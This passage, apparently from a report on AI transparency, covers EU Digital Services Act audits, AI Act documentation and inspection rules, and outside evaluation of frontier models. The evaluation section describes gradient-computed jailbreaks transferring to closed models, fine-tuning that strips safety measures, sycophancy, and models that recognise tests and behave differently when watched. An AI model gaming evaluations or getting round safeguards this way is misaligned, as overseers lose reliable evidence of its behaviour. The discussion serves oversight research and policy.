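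The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a much broader independent audit every year. The audit covers nearly everything the law requires of them, including how they handle complaints, explain their recommendation systems, and assess and reduce the risks their services create for society.

The platform pays the auditor, but the law tries to protect the auditor's independence. The fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous year, and must not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to the relevant data and premises, which is far more access than ProPublica had to COMPAS or the Hague court had to SyRI.

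For each obligation, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. The overall opinion is negative if any conclusion is negative. A platform that failed on one obligation can therefore receive the same opinion as one that failed on twenty, so the individual conclusions are more informative. The platform has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not doing so and describe an alternative.

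The first 19 services came under these rules in 2023, and the first audit reports appeared around the end of November 2024. Negative overall opinions were common. Some auditors cautiously declined to reach a conclusion on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating, which left gaps on some of the most disputed questions.

The main dispute was about the criteria for compliance. Some obligations are easy to check, such as whether a platform has an archive of its advertisements. It is harder to check whether a platform has taken the required "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it identifies, because the law doesn't specify how much a measure must reduce a risk to count as effective. The Commission's audit rules require platforms to give auditors the benchmarks they use to judge their own compliance. Auditors may question these benchmarks,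 but many first-round reports relied on the platform's own definitions. An auditor who relies on these definitions can confirm that the platform met its own standard without establishing that the standard was high enough.

Researchers could supply some of the missing evidence. The law lets them request publicly accessible data, such as posts and the number of people who viewed them. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data to study risks to society. Yearly audits mostly check whether a platform did what the law requires, while a researcher with internal data could test whether a change to the recommendation system reduced the amount of harmful material teenagers saw.

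Platforms have resisted the first route. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data. On 5 December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros, the first fine under the Act. The three findings against X all concerned what people outside the company could see or check: it had obstructed researchers' access to public data, run an inadequate advertising archive, and misled users with a blue tick that anyone could buy.

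The Commission opened that case in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports came out, so the yearly audits did not start it. The Commission also prompted another early change in 2024, when it objected that TikTok had not assessed the risks before launching a scheme that paid users in points for watching videos. TikTok withdrew the scheme that year. The audits may have led to smaller changes, since platforms must respond to each recommendation. But the platforms describe those changes themselves, and it is hard to know which ones they would have made anyway.

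### Do weak audits give false assurance?

Many critics think a weak check can be worse than none, because it reassures people who would otherwise stay suspicious. Pi and colleagues cite critics who call some registers "transparency theater". Das and colleagues warn that Canada's register may offer "visibility without contestability", meaning people can see a system but cannot challenge what it does.

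An audit can mislead readers when it gives a conclusion without its basis. Suppose an auditor compares 50 women with 50 men and reports no statistically significant difference in selection rates. The statement may be true, but with groups this small the test would probably miss a gap between rates of 30 and 40 per cent. It misleads much less if the auditor also publishes the size of each group. New York's rules require this, along with the selection rates and the number of people whose group is unknown. An informed reader can therefore see when a result means little, though most job applicants will not do the calculation.

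Publication also lets others check the regulator's work. Because the law required employers to post their audits and notices, the Comptroller could see when these were missing and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one. Without a duty to publish, the city's single case would have been the only figure available. This is a reason to keep a weak scheme and strengthen it, but not to trust its results in the meantime.

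A weak audit does the most damage when passing it protects an organisation from further scrutiny. The Digital Services Act avoids this because the Commission can investigate and fine a platform whatever its auditor concluded. The Hague court took a similar approach when it gave no weight to a validation that the state would not let anyone see. If a law made a positive audit opinion a defence against penalties, even an undeserved opinion would protect a company, and companies would have good reason to look for the least demanding auditor.

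New York's audits also gave less assurance than the objection implies. Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers and could find no audit report for 373 of them. People who applied to those employers needed a law requiring each employer to state publicly whether it used a covered tool, and an agency that looked for employers that failed to do so. Better statistics would not have helped these applicants.

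## 2021 to 2026: Logs, documents and inspection under the EU AI Act

New York's law requires one kind of audit for hiring tools. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force on 1 August 2024, covers the same tools but imposes many more duties. According to the Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it may be hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged, for example in hiring. Although the law is meant to address this problem, only one article gives the people affected a right to an explanation, and far more of the text concerns documents, logs and inspections.

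Recital 27 in the Act's preamble defines transparency broadly, as developing and using AI systems in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability", telling people when they are dealing with AI, telling deployers what a system can and cannot do, and telling the people affected about their rights. This definition closely follows the European expert group's 2019 guidelines. The recital lists all seven of the group's principles and defines all but accountability, under which the group had placed auditability.

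Such a broad definition could have let a company provide a log to someone who needed an explanation. The articles mostly prevent this by setting separate duties owed to different recipients.

Suppose a software firm sells a tool that ranks CVs to a supermarket chain. The firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment software of this kind among its high-risk uses. In early 2028 the chain receives 900 applications for 30 warehouse jobs. The tool ranks one man 412th, and the chain rejects him. (The example is set in 2028 because the EU has postponed most duties for such tools until December 2027.)

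### What the employer and the public can read

Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the firm to supply the chain with instructions for use. These must cover the tool's intended purpose, the accuracy found in testing, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and the arrangements for human oversight. The firm must report performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", and describe the tool's ability to explain its output only "where applicable".

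The firm can measure accuracy by comparing its rankings with recruiters' past choices or with the later performance of the people employers hired. The resulting figure should be read with caution, because the firm cannot observe how rejected applicants would have done in the job, just as the bank cannot observe how refused borrowers would have done with a loan.

The firm writes the instructions for the employer, but the public can read them too. Under Article 49, the firm must register the tool in an EU database before selling it. Annex VIII requires the entry to include the tool's purpose, a short description of its data and operating logic, the countries where it is available, the firm's declaration that it complies with the Act, and an electronic copy of the instructions. A journalist could compare the stated accuracy of every registered CV-ranking tool. If a firm left results for men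 and women out of the instructions because it decided they were not "appropriate" to include, they would be missing from the database too.

The applicant will not learn from the entry that the supermarket uses the tool. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database, only deployers that are public bodies or act for one have to register. A city council that bought the same tool would have to register its use and add a summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment.

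Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go in a section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. The 2021 proposal would have made the whole database public. Without public access, people may not be able to find out that a system is processing their data, which was also the position of residents whose data SyRI processed.

A provider may also conclude that a tool in an area listed in Annex III is not high-risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but it must still register the tool. This is an improvement on New York, where an employer can decide that the law does not cover its software without telling anyone.

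Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026 to simplify the Act, shortened these entries. It deleted the summary of the provider's reasons for considering the tool not high-risk and the list of countries where the tool is on sale. A reader can still see which exemption the provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks it applies, which is what an outsider would most need to dispute it. The provider must document its reasoning, and authorities can ask for it. The final text is a compromise, since the Commission had proposed to abolish this registration.

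Article 50 is one of two articles that require notices to individuals. Providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, and must mark synthetic content in a form that machines can detect. According to the European Commission's summary, deployers must disclose deepfakes, the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and AI-written text on matters of public interest that no person has reviewed. If the supermarket used a chatbot to interview applicants, Article 50 would apply to the chatbot, but not to software that ranks their CVs without interacting with them.

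Article 50 of the Act has applied since August 2026 and entitles applicants to know when they are talking to a machine. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, but that duty has been postponed, so applicants are not yet entitled to know that a machine has ranked them.

### Documents, logs and a self-assessment

The technical documentation gives the most detailed account of the tool. Under Article 11, it must show that the tool complies and give authorities the information they need to assess this. Annex IV lists the required contents (current text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The firm must record its main design choices and the reasons for them, where its training data came from, how it labelled the data and how it tested the tool. It must also include the test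 reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, and keep the file for ten years.

The file would be a good starting point for the audits that researchers have proposed, but it is meant for officials, and neither the supermarket nor the applicant has a right to see it. Since the 2026 amendments, small mid-cap companies, the next size above small and medium-sized ones, may also complete a simplified form.

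Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. Article 12 does not list reconstructing a decision for the person affected as a purpose of the logs.

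The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for CV-ranking tools, so the firm could record version changes and malfunctions but not whether a recruiter ever opened the CV ranked 412th. If the supermarket claims that its staff read every application, such a log would leave the claim undecidable in Nian and colleagues' sense. An authority could fairly object that the Act requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", since the tool affects people's careers, but the firm would have designed the log long before anyone raised that objection.

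The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. An applicant who learns a year later that the chain hired hardly anyone over 50 may find the logs gone. In practice, companies may not manage to keep logs for even six months. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

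Before the sale, the tool must also pass a conformity assessment. Under Article 43, the provider of a hiring tool carries out this assessment itself, without an outside examiner. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and verifies that it designed the tool as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking to show compliance.

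Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. High-risk AI in products such as medical devices follows the product's own assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body. The reason given in the Act's preamble is that certifiers have experience with product safety, while other AI systems pose different kinds of risk. The preamble describes this limit on outside assessment as suitable for "an initial phase".

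New York is stricter than the EU on one point, because it requires an independent audit. The EU assessment covers far more, including data quality, oversight and security, but it does not require anyone outside the firm to review these before the tool goes on sale.

### What an inspector can demand

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can close this gap after the sale. Article 74 gives them full access to the provider's documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate.

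Source code is harder to obtain. The authority must give reasons and show that it needs the code to assess conformity. It must also have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

This order of work is sensible for a CV-ranking tool. If the firm had hidden a rule against women, comparing how the tool ranked men and women would reveal the discrimination, as it would have in Slack and colleagues' credit experiment. The code would still be the best evidence that the firm had hidden the rule deliberately. A firm could also try to delay an investigation by disputing whether the authority had exhausted the alternatives.

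Article 77 originally let equality bodies and other agencies that protect fundamental rights demand documentation directly. Since the 2026 amendments, they have to ask the market surveillance authority, which obtains the material from the provider or deployer if necessary. The amended article covers "any information or documentation", and the agencies keep any direct powers they have under other laws. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone's rights were infringed, the agency can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system. For the rejected applicant, this test is the closest the Act comes to an independent evaluation of the hiring tool, but he cannot order one himself.

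When a company builds a tool, such as a recruitment assistant, on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises the company as provider. The 2026 regulation allows the office to enter business premises, copy or seal records, order a company to retain data, and appoint outside auditors. To enforce its orders, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. It can also order a company to provide access to a system and "explanations relating to" it. These explanations go to an inspector, who can compare them with the system itself.

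An authority can use all these powers without waiting for a complaint, but the Act sets no minimum number of inspections. The Comptroller's review in New York showed that an enforcement agency may find little if it relies on complaints.

### What the rejected applicant can ask for

Article 86 entitles the man ranked 412th to ask the supermarket for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the supermarket based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on him, and he must believe that these harm his health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt.

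Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so most people who receive a fully automated decision will still rely on the GDPR, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argued in an opinion piece that Article 86 "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right and may have little practical effect.

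An advantage of Article 86 over the GDPR right is that it also covers decisions that a person genuinely reviews. Credit scoring is another high-risk use, so Article 86 would apply to the bank's borderline refusals.

The required content of the explanation is less certain. The supermarket might reply, "Our software ranked you 412th of 900, and we interviewed the top 120." That describes the tool's role and arguably the main element of the decision, but it doesn't explain his rank. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that an explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. The reply is inadequate by that standard. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly about the GDPR, so it may well interpret Article 86 the same way.

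The supermarket may have nothing more to tell him if the software firm's instructions do not describe how to explain a ranking. If the supermarket gives a false reason, he cannot see the log that would contradict it, but he can complain to the market surveillance authority, which can investigate. Article 86 is not on the Act's list of duties with a fixed maximum fine, so national law largely determines the penalty for a private employer that ignores a request.

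### Documents and tests for general-purpose models

If the firm built its tool on another company's language model, its own documentation is limited by what that company provides. The Act therefore requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models for the AI Office and for companies that build on them, and to publish a summary of the training content.

Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice for these duties, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The code's transparency chapter has a form for documenting the model's properties, licences, permitted uses, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. The form specifies who may receive each item: the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. The hiring firm would learn which inputs the model accepts and how it may use the model, but not how much computing power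 went into training it. Authorities receive their part only on request. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the information but does not require it.

The chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for those trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Signatories should have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to testing it internally, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or they searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. Signatories that rely on a failed search must account for the extra uncertainty in their risk assessment.

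After release, signatories should give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model, to its chains of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and may not normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The ACM called for similar terms in 2022. Signatories still choose which evaluators to admit, and the access may not be enough to produce reliable results.

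Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses to sign must still meet the legal duties and show in some other way that it does. Signing does not prove compliance, since the preamble to the 2026 regulation describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption of conformity.

Article 92 is the compulsory counterpart to these invitations. It lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the documents it has requested are insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline, and a provider that refuses access risks a fine.

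Article 92 separates evaluation from explanation more clearly than any other part of the Act, because the AI Office can test what a model does even if nobody understands how it does it. The article covers only general-purpose models. The national authority is responsible for testing the supermarket's tool, even if the fault lies in the underlying model.

### Does the Act favour secrecy?

In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) criticised the Commission's proposal for weakening the meaning of transparency. They distinguished disclosure, where outsiders see documents or data directly, from communication, where the organisation that holds the information describes it to them. An explanation is communication, so the organisation decides what to include and outsiders cannot check it.

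Busuioc and colleagues argue that treating explanation as transparency makes secrecy look acceptable, because opening the black box no longer seems necessary. Their example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a learning algorithm disproportionately flagged citizens with a migration background. Families who tried to challenge the results learned that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs. They conclude that information governance under the proposed AI Act was "mainly about secrecy not about visibility".

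Busuioc and colleagues argue that disclosing raw documents can help citizens even if most would get nothing from reading them, because journalists, lawyers, academics and campaign groups can read them and report problems. ProPublica's study of COMPAS, which relied on public records, supports this argument. Busuioc and colleagues also accept that disclosure has costs and is not enough for accountability.

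The final Act added the right to explanation to the proposal they read and required public bodies to register their use of high-risk systems, but it also created the closed section of the database. The documents for the supermarket's tool go to the following readers.

| | Written or held by | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry and declaration of conformity | Software firm | Anyone |
| Instructions for use | Software firm | The supermarket, and anyone through the database |
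| Notice that the tool is in use | Supermarket | Applicants, and existing workers if it affects them |
| Explanation of a rejection | Supermarket | The applicant who asks for it |
| Logs | Firm and supermarket, as far as each controls them | Authorities |
| Technical documentation, including test reports | Software firm | Authorities |
| Training and test data | Software firm | Authorities |
| Source code | Software firm | Authorities, as a last resort |

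The public documents contain the firm's claims, but everything that would let a reader check them is in the last four rows. The criticism still holds in this respect, although the public instructions for use provide more than Busuioc and colleagues' conclusion suggests.

Keeping some of these documents confidential is reasonable because the training data may contain thousands of people's career histories, applicants could exploit published weights, and competitors could copy published code. Confidentiality can also help inspectors, since a firm has less reason to resist giving them data if they won't share it. Article 78 therefore requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code.

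These reasons are weaker for the test reports. A table of how the tool ranked men and women, or older and younger applicants, would reveal no one's career history and give little help to a competitor. New York already requires employers to publish selection rates by sex and ethnicity. The EU could have done the same by removing the words "when appropriate" from Article 13. Currently, the firm first decides whether providing these results is appropriate, and an authority may or may not review that decision.

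Confidential access is a reasonable substitute for publication only if authorities use it. The AI Act's inspections could compensate for secrecy, a safeguard the Hague court found missing from SyRI, but only at firms that authorities inspect.

### What applies in December 2026

The Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Three weeks before that date, the European Union adopted the amending regulation, which postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, the part on high-risk systems. Most of the other start dates did not change.

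| | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; models already on the market then have until August 2027 |
| Commission's power to test these models and fine their providers | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Notices and labels (Article 50) | In force since 2 August 2026; providers of older generative systems had until 2 December to mark their output |
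| Instructions, technical documentation, logs and deployers' duties (Articles 11 to 13, 19 and 26) | From 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Conformity assessment, registration and the right to explanation (Articles 43, 49 and 86) | Not postponed by name, but dependent on the postponed rules |

It is unclear whether Article 86, in the last row, already applies to hiring tools. It is in Chapter IX, which the regulation did not postpone, so a job applicant rejected today might try to use it. The employer could object that the article covers "high-risk" systems, and that the rule classifying the uses in Annex III as high-risk is in a postponed section. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly. The employer seems to have the better argument, since the Act has no other rule that would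 make a hiring tool high-risk, but no court has settled the point. The same problem affects registration.

Tools already on sale may be exempt for longer, because the high-risk rules will apply to a system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the regulation's preamble, selling a single unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. If the software firm sold its CV-ranking tool to one customer in November 2027, it could keep selling the unchanged tool to private employers without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Loi's question of whether a retrained system is still the same system will now have legal consequences, because a firm that retrains its model every month will want to argue that the design has not changed.

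The legislators attributed the postponement mainly to delays in writing the technical standards and in setting up many of the national authorities. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in 2023, with an original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025, a draft on quality management became the first to reach public consultation. Another covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the Commission has published the reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

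The European Commission had proposed to start the high-risk duties once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, or by a final date at the latest. The adopted regulation sets fixed dates instead. The Commission must have the support ready in time, but the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are not finished. The Act itself requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Without a standard, the software firm would have to decide what that means for a tool that ranks CVs, and an authority that disagreed would have to argue the point case by case.

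## 2023 to 2026: Outside evaluation of general-purpose models

A rejected job applicant or borrower can ask about one decision, but a general-purpose model writes code, answers medical questions and drafts letters for millions of people, and most of its outputs are not decisions about anyone. Explaining one answer would do little to settle the claims that most concern governments, such as the claim that the model won't help a novice break into a hospital's computers. Checking such a claim requires testing the model. From about 2023, much of the debate was therefore about who may test these models and how much access testers should get.

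Academic researchers had mostly evaluated models whose parameters, data and methods were public, according to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). Outside evaluation became an urgent question when the developers of the leading models stopped publishing such details. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's architecture, citing "the competitive landscape". Meanwhile, governments were starting to rely on test results. An American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required the developers of certain models to share their test results with the federal government.

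### What each level of access allows

Casper and colleagues sort access to a model into levels. The levels involve three technical terms. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. *Gradients* show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model a little further on new examples.

| | What the evaluator gets | What this makes possible |
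|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated trial and error |
| Grey-box | Also sees some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Runs any analysis on the model, but cannot copy it | Attacks guided by gradients, study of the internals, fine-tuning |
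| White-box | Has the weights themselves | The same, plus copying the model |
| Outside-the-box | Reads code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results | Checks on data and methods, and better-aimed tests |

The last level is separate from the others, because an evaluator may have the documents without the model, or the model without the documents.

Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses to write malicious software. An evaluator with black-box access sends 10,000 requests for such software, and the model refuses them all. This sample is statistical evidence for the claim, but it can't prove that the model would refuse every such request.

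```
(1 - p)^n  =  0.05      which gives      p  =  about 3 / n

n   requests drawn at random from real use, none of which the model fulfilled
p   the highest failure rate still compatible with that result (95% confidence)
```

Even with 10,000 refusals, the true failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. If the service received a million such requests a year, it might fulfil 300 of them. Attackers also don't choose their requests at random, but look for ones the service will fulfil. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot, without further assumptions, guarantee that there are none.

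Grey-box access makes the measurement more precise. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30 per cent of the time, an evaluator who estimates that rate by asking the question 100 times will typically be off by four or five percentage points. An evaluator who can see the model's output probabilities can read the 30 per cent directly.

An evaluator with access to a model's gradients can calculate which changes to a request would weaken the model's refusal, instead of guessing. Researchers used this method to compute attacks on an openly available model and found that they also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose gradients nobody outside the companies had. Several of these were among the most effective attacks on the two closed models. An evaluator restricted to ordinary queries may therefore test a model less severely than a determined attacker would.

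Evaluators can fine-tune a model to test whether it still has an ability that it has learned not to show. Several research teams have found that training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety measures. An evaluator who tested only the model's refusals would miss this weakness, which matters if thieves could steal the weights or if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

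Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to illustrate the value of access to a model's internals. An evaluator who can only query the model can only collect examples and look for flattery. An evaluator with access to the internals can train a simple classifier to work out from the model's activations whether the user has said they are conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't, the model is less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. A weak classifier provides weaker evidence, because it might miss information that the model does use.

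Documents can reveal faults that are hard to find from a model's outputs. Researchers who examined widely used training data sets found hateful content, sexual content and images of child abuse in them. A developer's internal test results also show an evaluator what the developer has not yet tested.

Help from the developer's staff is the most awkward kind of access. After METR tested an Anthropic model, the company wrote that it could have helped find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach. Developers have most of the expertise needed to get a model to perform at its limit, but a developer that helps design a test also gains influence over it. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers answer evaluators' specific requests in good faith, which at least lets the evaluator decide when to ask.

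### Are queries enough?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit. Queries produce concrete evidence about the system being audited, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Auditors can also use them to look for problems before anyone is harmed. According to the paper, the results "are guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice.

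That guarantee holds only if the model behaves in the test as it does in use and the developer supplies the same version that it sells. The first condition cannot be assumed for models that recognise tests. The paper is otherwise closer to Casper and colleagues than the two titles suggest, because it treats black-box access as a minimum and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Casper and colleagues do not dismiss queries, but they want deeper access where people expect more scrutiny, and they want every audit report to state what access the auditor had. Without that statement, readers cannot tell whether "we found no dangerous behaviour" followed a week of queries or a month of fine-tuning.

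When Google lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act in 2021, it argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Kroll and colleagues doubt the value of source code, which lends Google's argument some support, but their doubts don't extend to weights, activations or training data.

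### Both sides have secrets

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists developers' reasons for refusing access. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, and anyone who copies the weights gets the model without paying for the training. Architecture and training methods are valuable to competitors, because improvements in them have roughly halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. Training data may contain users' private information. Details of the safeguards would help people get around them.

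Other reasons on their list deserve less sympathy. A developer may keep its data secret to make copyright claims harder to prove. It may also be vague about model versions so that it can submit a cautious model for evaluation and sell a more useful one.

Casper and colleagues think developers can manage the legitimate risks in three ways. The technical way is to keep the model on the developer's servers and let the auditor run analyses through an interface, perhaps after the auditor has developed them on a mock version. Some harmless-looking outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so someone has to settle disputes over particular requests. The physical way is to have the auditor work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. The legal way is to use confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest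 like those for financial auditors. They add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another.

Bucknall and colleagues object that all these measures protect only the developer, although evaluators also have secrets, mainly their test questions and scoring methods. The paper uses sets to define the conflict.

```
P_M   what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator
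P_E   what the evaluator wants to keep from the owner
R_M   what the owner needs from the evaluator
R_E   what the evaluator needs from the owner

privacy problem          P_M and R_E overlap, or P_E and R_M overlap
mutual privacy problem   both pairs overlap
```

In the malware example, the evaluator needs the model's internals (R_E), which the developer wants to protect (P_M). The evaluator also has 500 unpublished test tasks to protect (P_E). The developer wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits (R_M), rather than the tasks themselves, but the obvious way to get that assurance is to watch what the evaluator does. Keeping the model on the developer's servers protects the internals but makes the test tasks harder to protect, because every task then passes through a system on which the developer can record it.

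A developer that has seen the tasks could train on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the next result worthless. It could also improve the measured score without improving anything else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and the car's speed. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and still controls the model. Because of this risk, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private questions away from it.

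The easiest remedy is to give each version of a model an arbitrary identifier, so that evaluators and customers can check that they have the same one without learning anything about its design. A neutral intermediary could watch the whole evaluation and confirm to each side what it needs to know, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Developers might one day be able to use cryptography to prove that they were not recording an evaluator's queries, though Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that had achieved this. Secure hardware can already run a test without fully exposing either side's secrets, but the demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues describe could only run benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

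One objection to secret tests is that nobody can judge the quality of an evaluation whose methods are hidden. Bucknall and colleagues find this compelling and suggest that a trusted body could accredit evaluators, or that secrecy could vary with the sensitivity of the subject. Evaluators can also often publish how they built and scored a test without releasing the questions.

Evaluations have mostly taken place under voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse to take part. Technology would not fix this imbalance of power. In the EU, the AI Office can compel access under Article 92 of the AI Act, but evaluators working on their own cannot.

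### From a policy recommendation to a checklist

In March 2024, the U.S. National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on information policy, recommended access for evaluators in its *AI Accountability Policy Report*. The NTIA treated disclosure and access as inputs to independent evaluation, and evaluation as a basis for holding companies responsible. It recommended that the government require independent audits and inspections of high-risk systems where needed. Many commenters on its plans wanted the type of evaluation to depend on the level of risk. The NTIA also warned that standards might lag behind the need for evaluations, in which case evaluators would have to earn trust through their own criteria and methods.

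The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, preferred to let developers decide case by case whether outsiders check their claims. In its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), internal teams carry out the two main stages of risk assessment, first assessing what a model can do and then assessing the safeguards. Outsiders may support either stage "where appropriate", to confirm results or add expertise.

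In response, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, produced *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard and checklist dated 4 December 2025. Transluce, the non-profit research organisation that founded and chairs the Forum, lists it on its *Governance* page. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions, which appear below with examples of how the malware evaluation might fail to meet each one.

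| | What AEF-1 asks for | How the malware evaluation might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Open-ended queries at least, and ideally the model's internals | The developer approves each prompt in advance |
| Resources | Enough computing power and time to explore and repeat tests | The evaluator gets two days before the release |
| Analytic autonomy | The evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results | The developer edits the summary |
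| Disclosure of methods | The evaluator reveals how it reached its findings | The report gives a score and nothing else |

The first two conditions come close to defining evaluability for a closed model. Even with a precise claim and a good test, an evaluator cannot complete the evaluation without enough time and queries.

AEF-1 also has rules on conflicts of interest, which Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, considers full of loopholes. He objects that its check on employment does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose if a competitor of the developer owns them, but the standard does not expressly forbid control by a competitor. It is also lenient about family and friends, and donors need not reveal their stakes in AI companies. He gives the hypothetical example of a man who evaluates the company he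 co-founded with his sister, who offers him a job at four times his salary during the evaluation.

Most of these gaps have obvious fixes, such as a waiting period between working for a developer and evaluating it, but the problem he raises about future access does not. Evaluators who hope to be invited back have an incentive to be lenient. Disclosure doesn't remove that incentive because the developer still decides whom to invite, so only access that the developer cannot withdraw would help.

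The question became more pressing in September 2026, when frontier AI companies called for outside organisations to work inside them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories at publication, welcomed the idea and set terms. Frontier companies should not own or govern the embedded evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on the findings. Each company should admit several organisations and let them say where their conclusions differ from one another's or from those of its staff. The letter asks for evaluations of the company's practices and of serious incidents, as well as of its models. Embedding would give evaluators much more access than queries do, and it resembles the secure rooms that Casper and colleagues proposed. Evaluators working on the developer's premises would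 still find it hard to keep test questions private.

### Taking part without control

AEF-1 assumes that the evaluator already has a model to test. Adan and colleagues, who work mainly at the universities of Oxford and the Witwatersrand, studied which evaluators get a model to test. In November 2026 they reported on AI evaluation projects concerned with Africa and on the joint tests run by an international network of government institutes.

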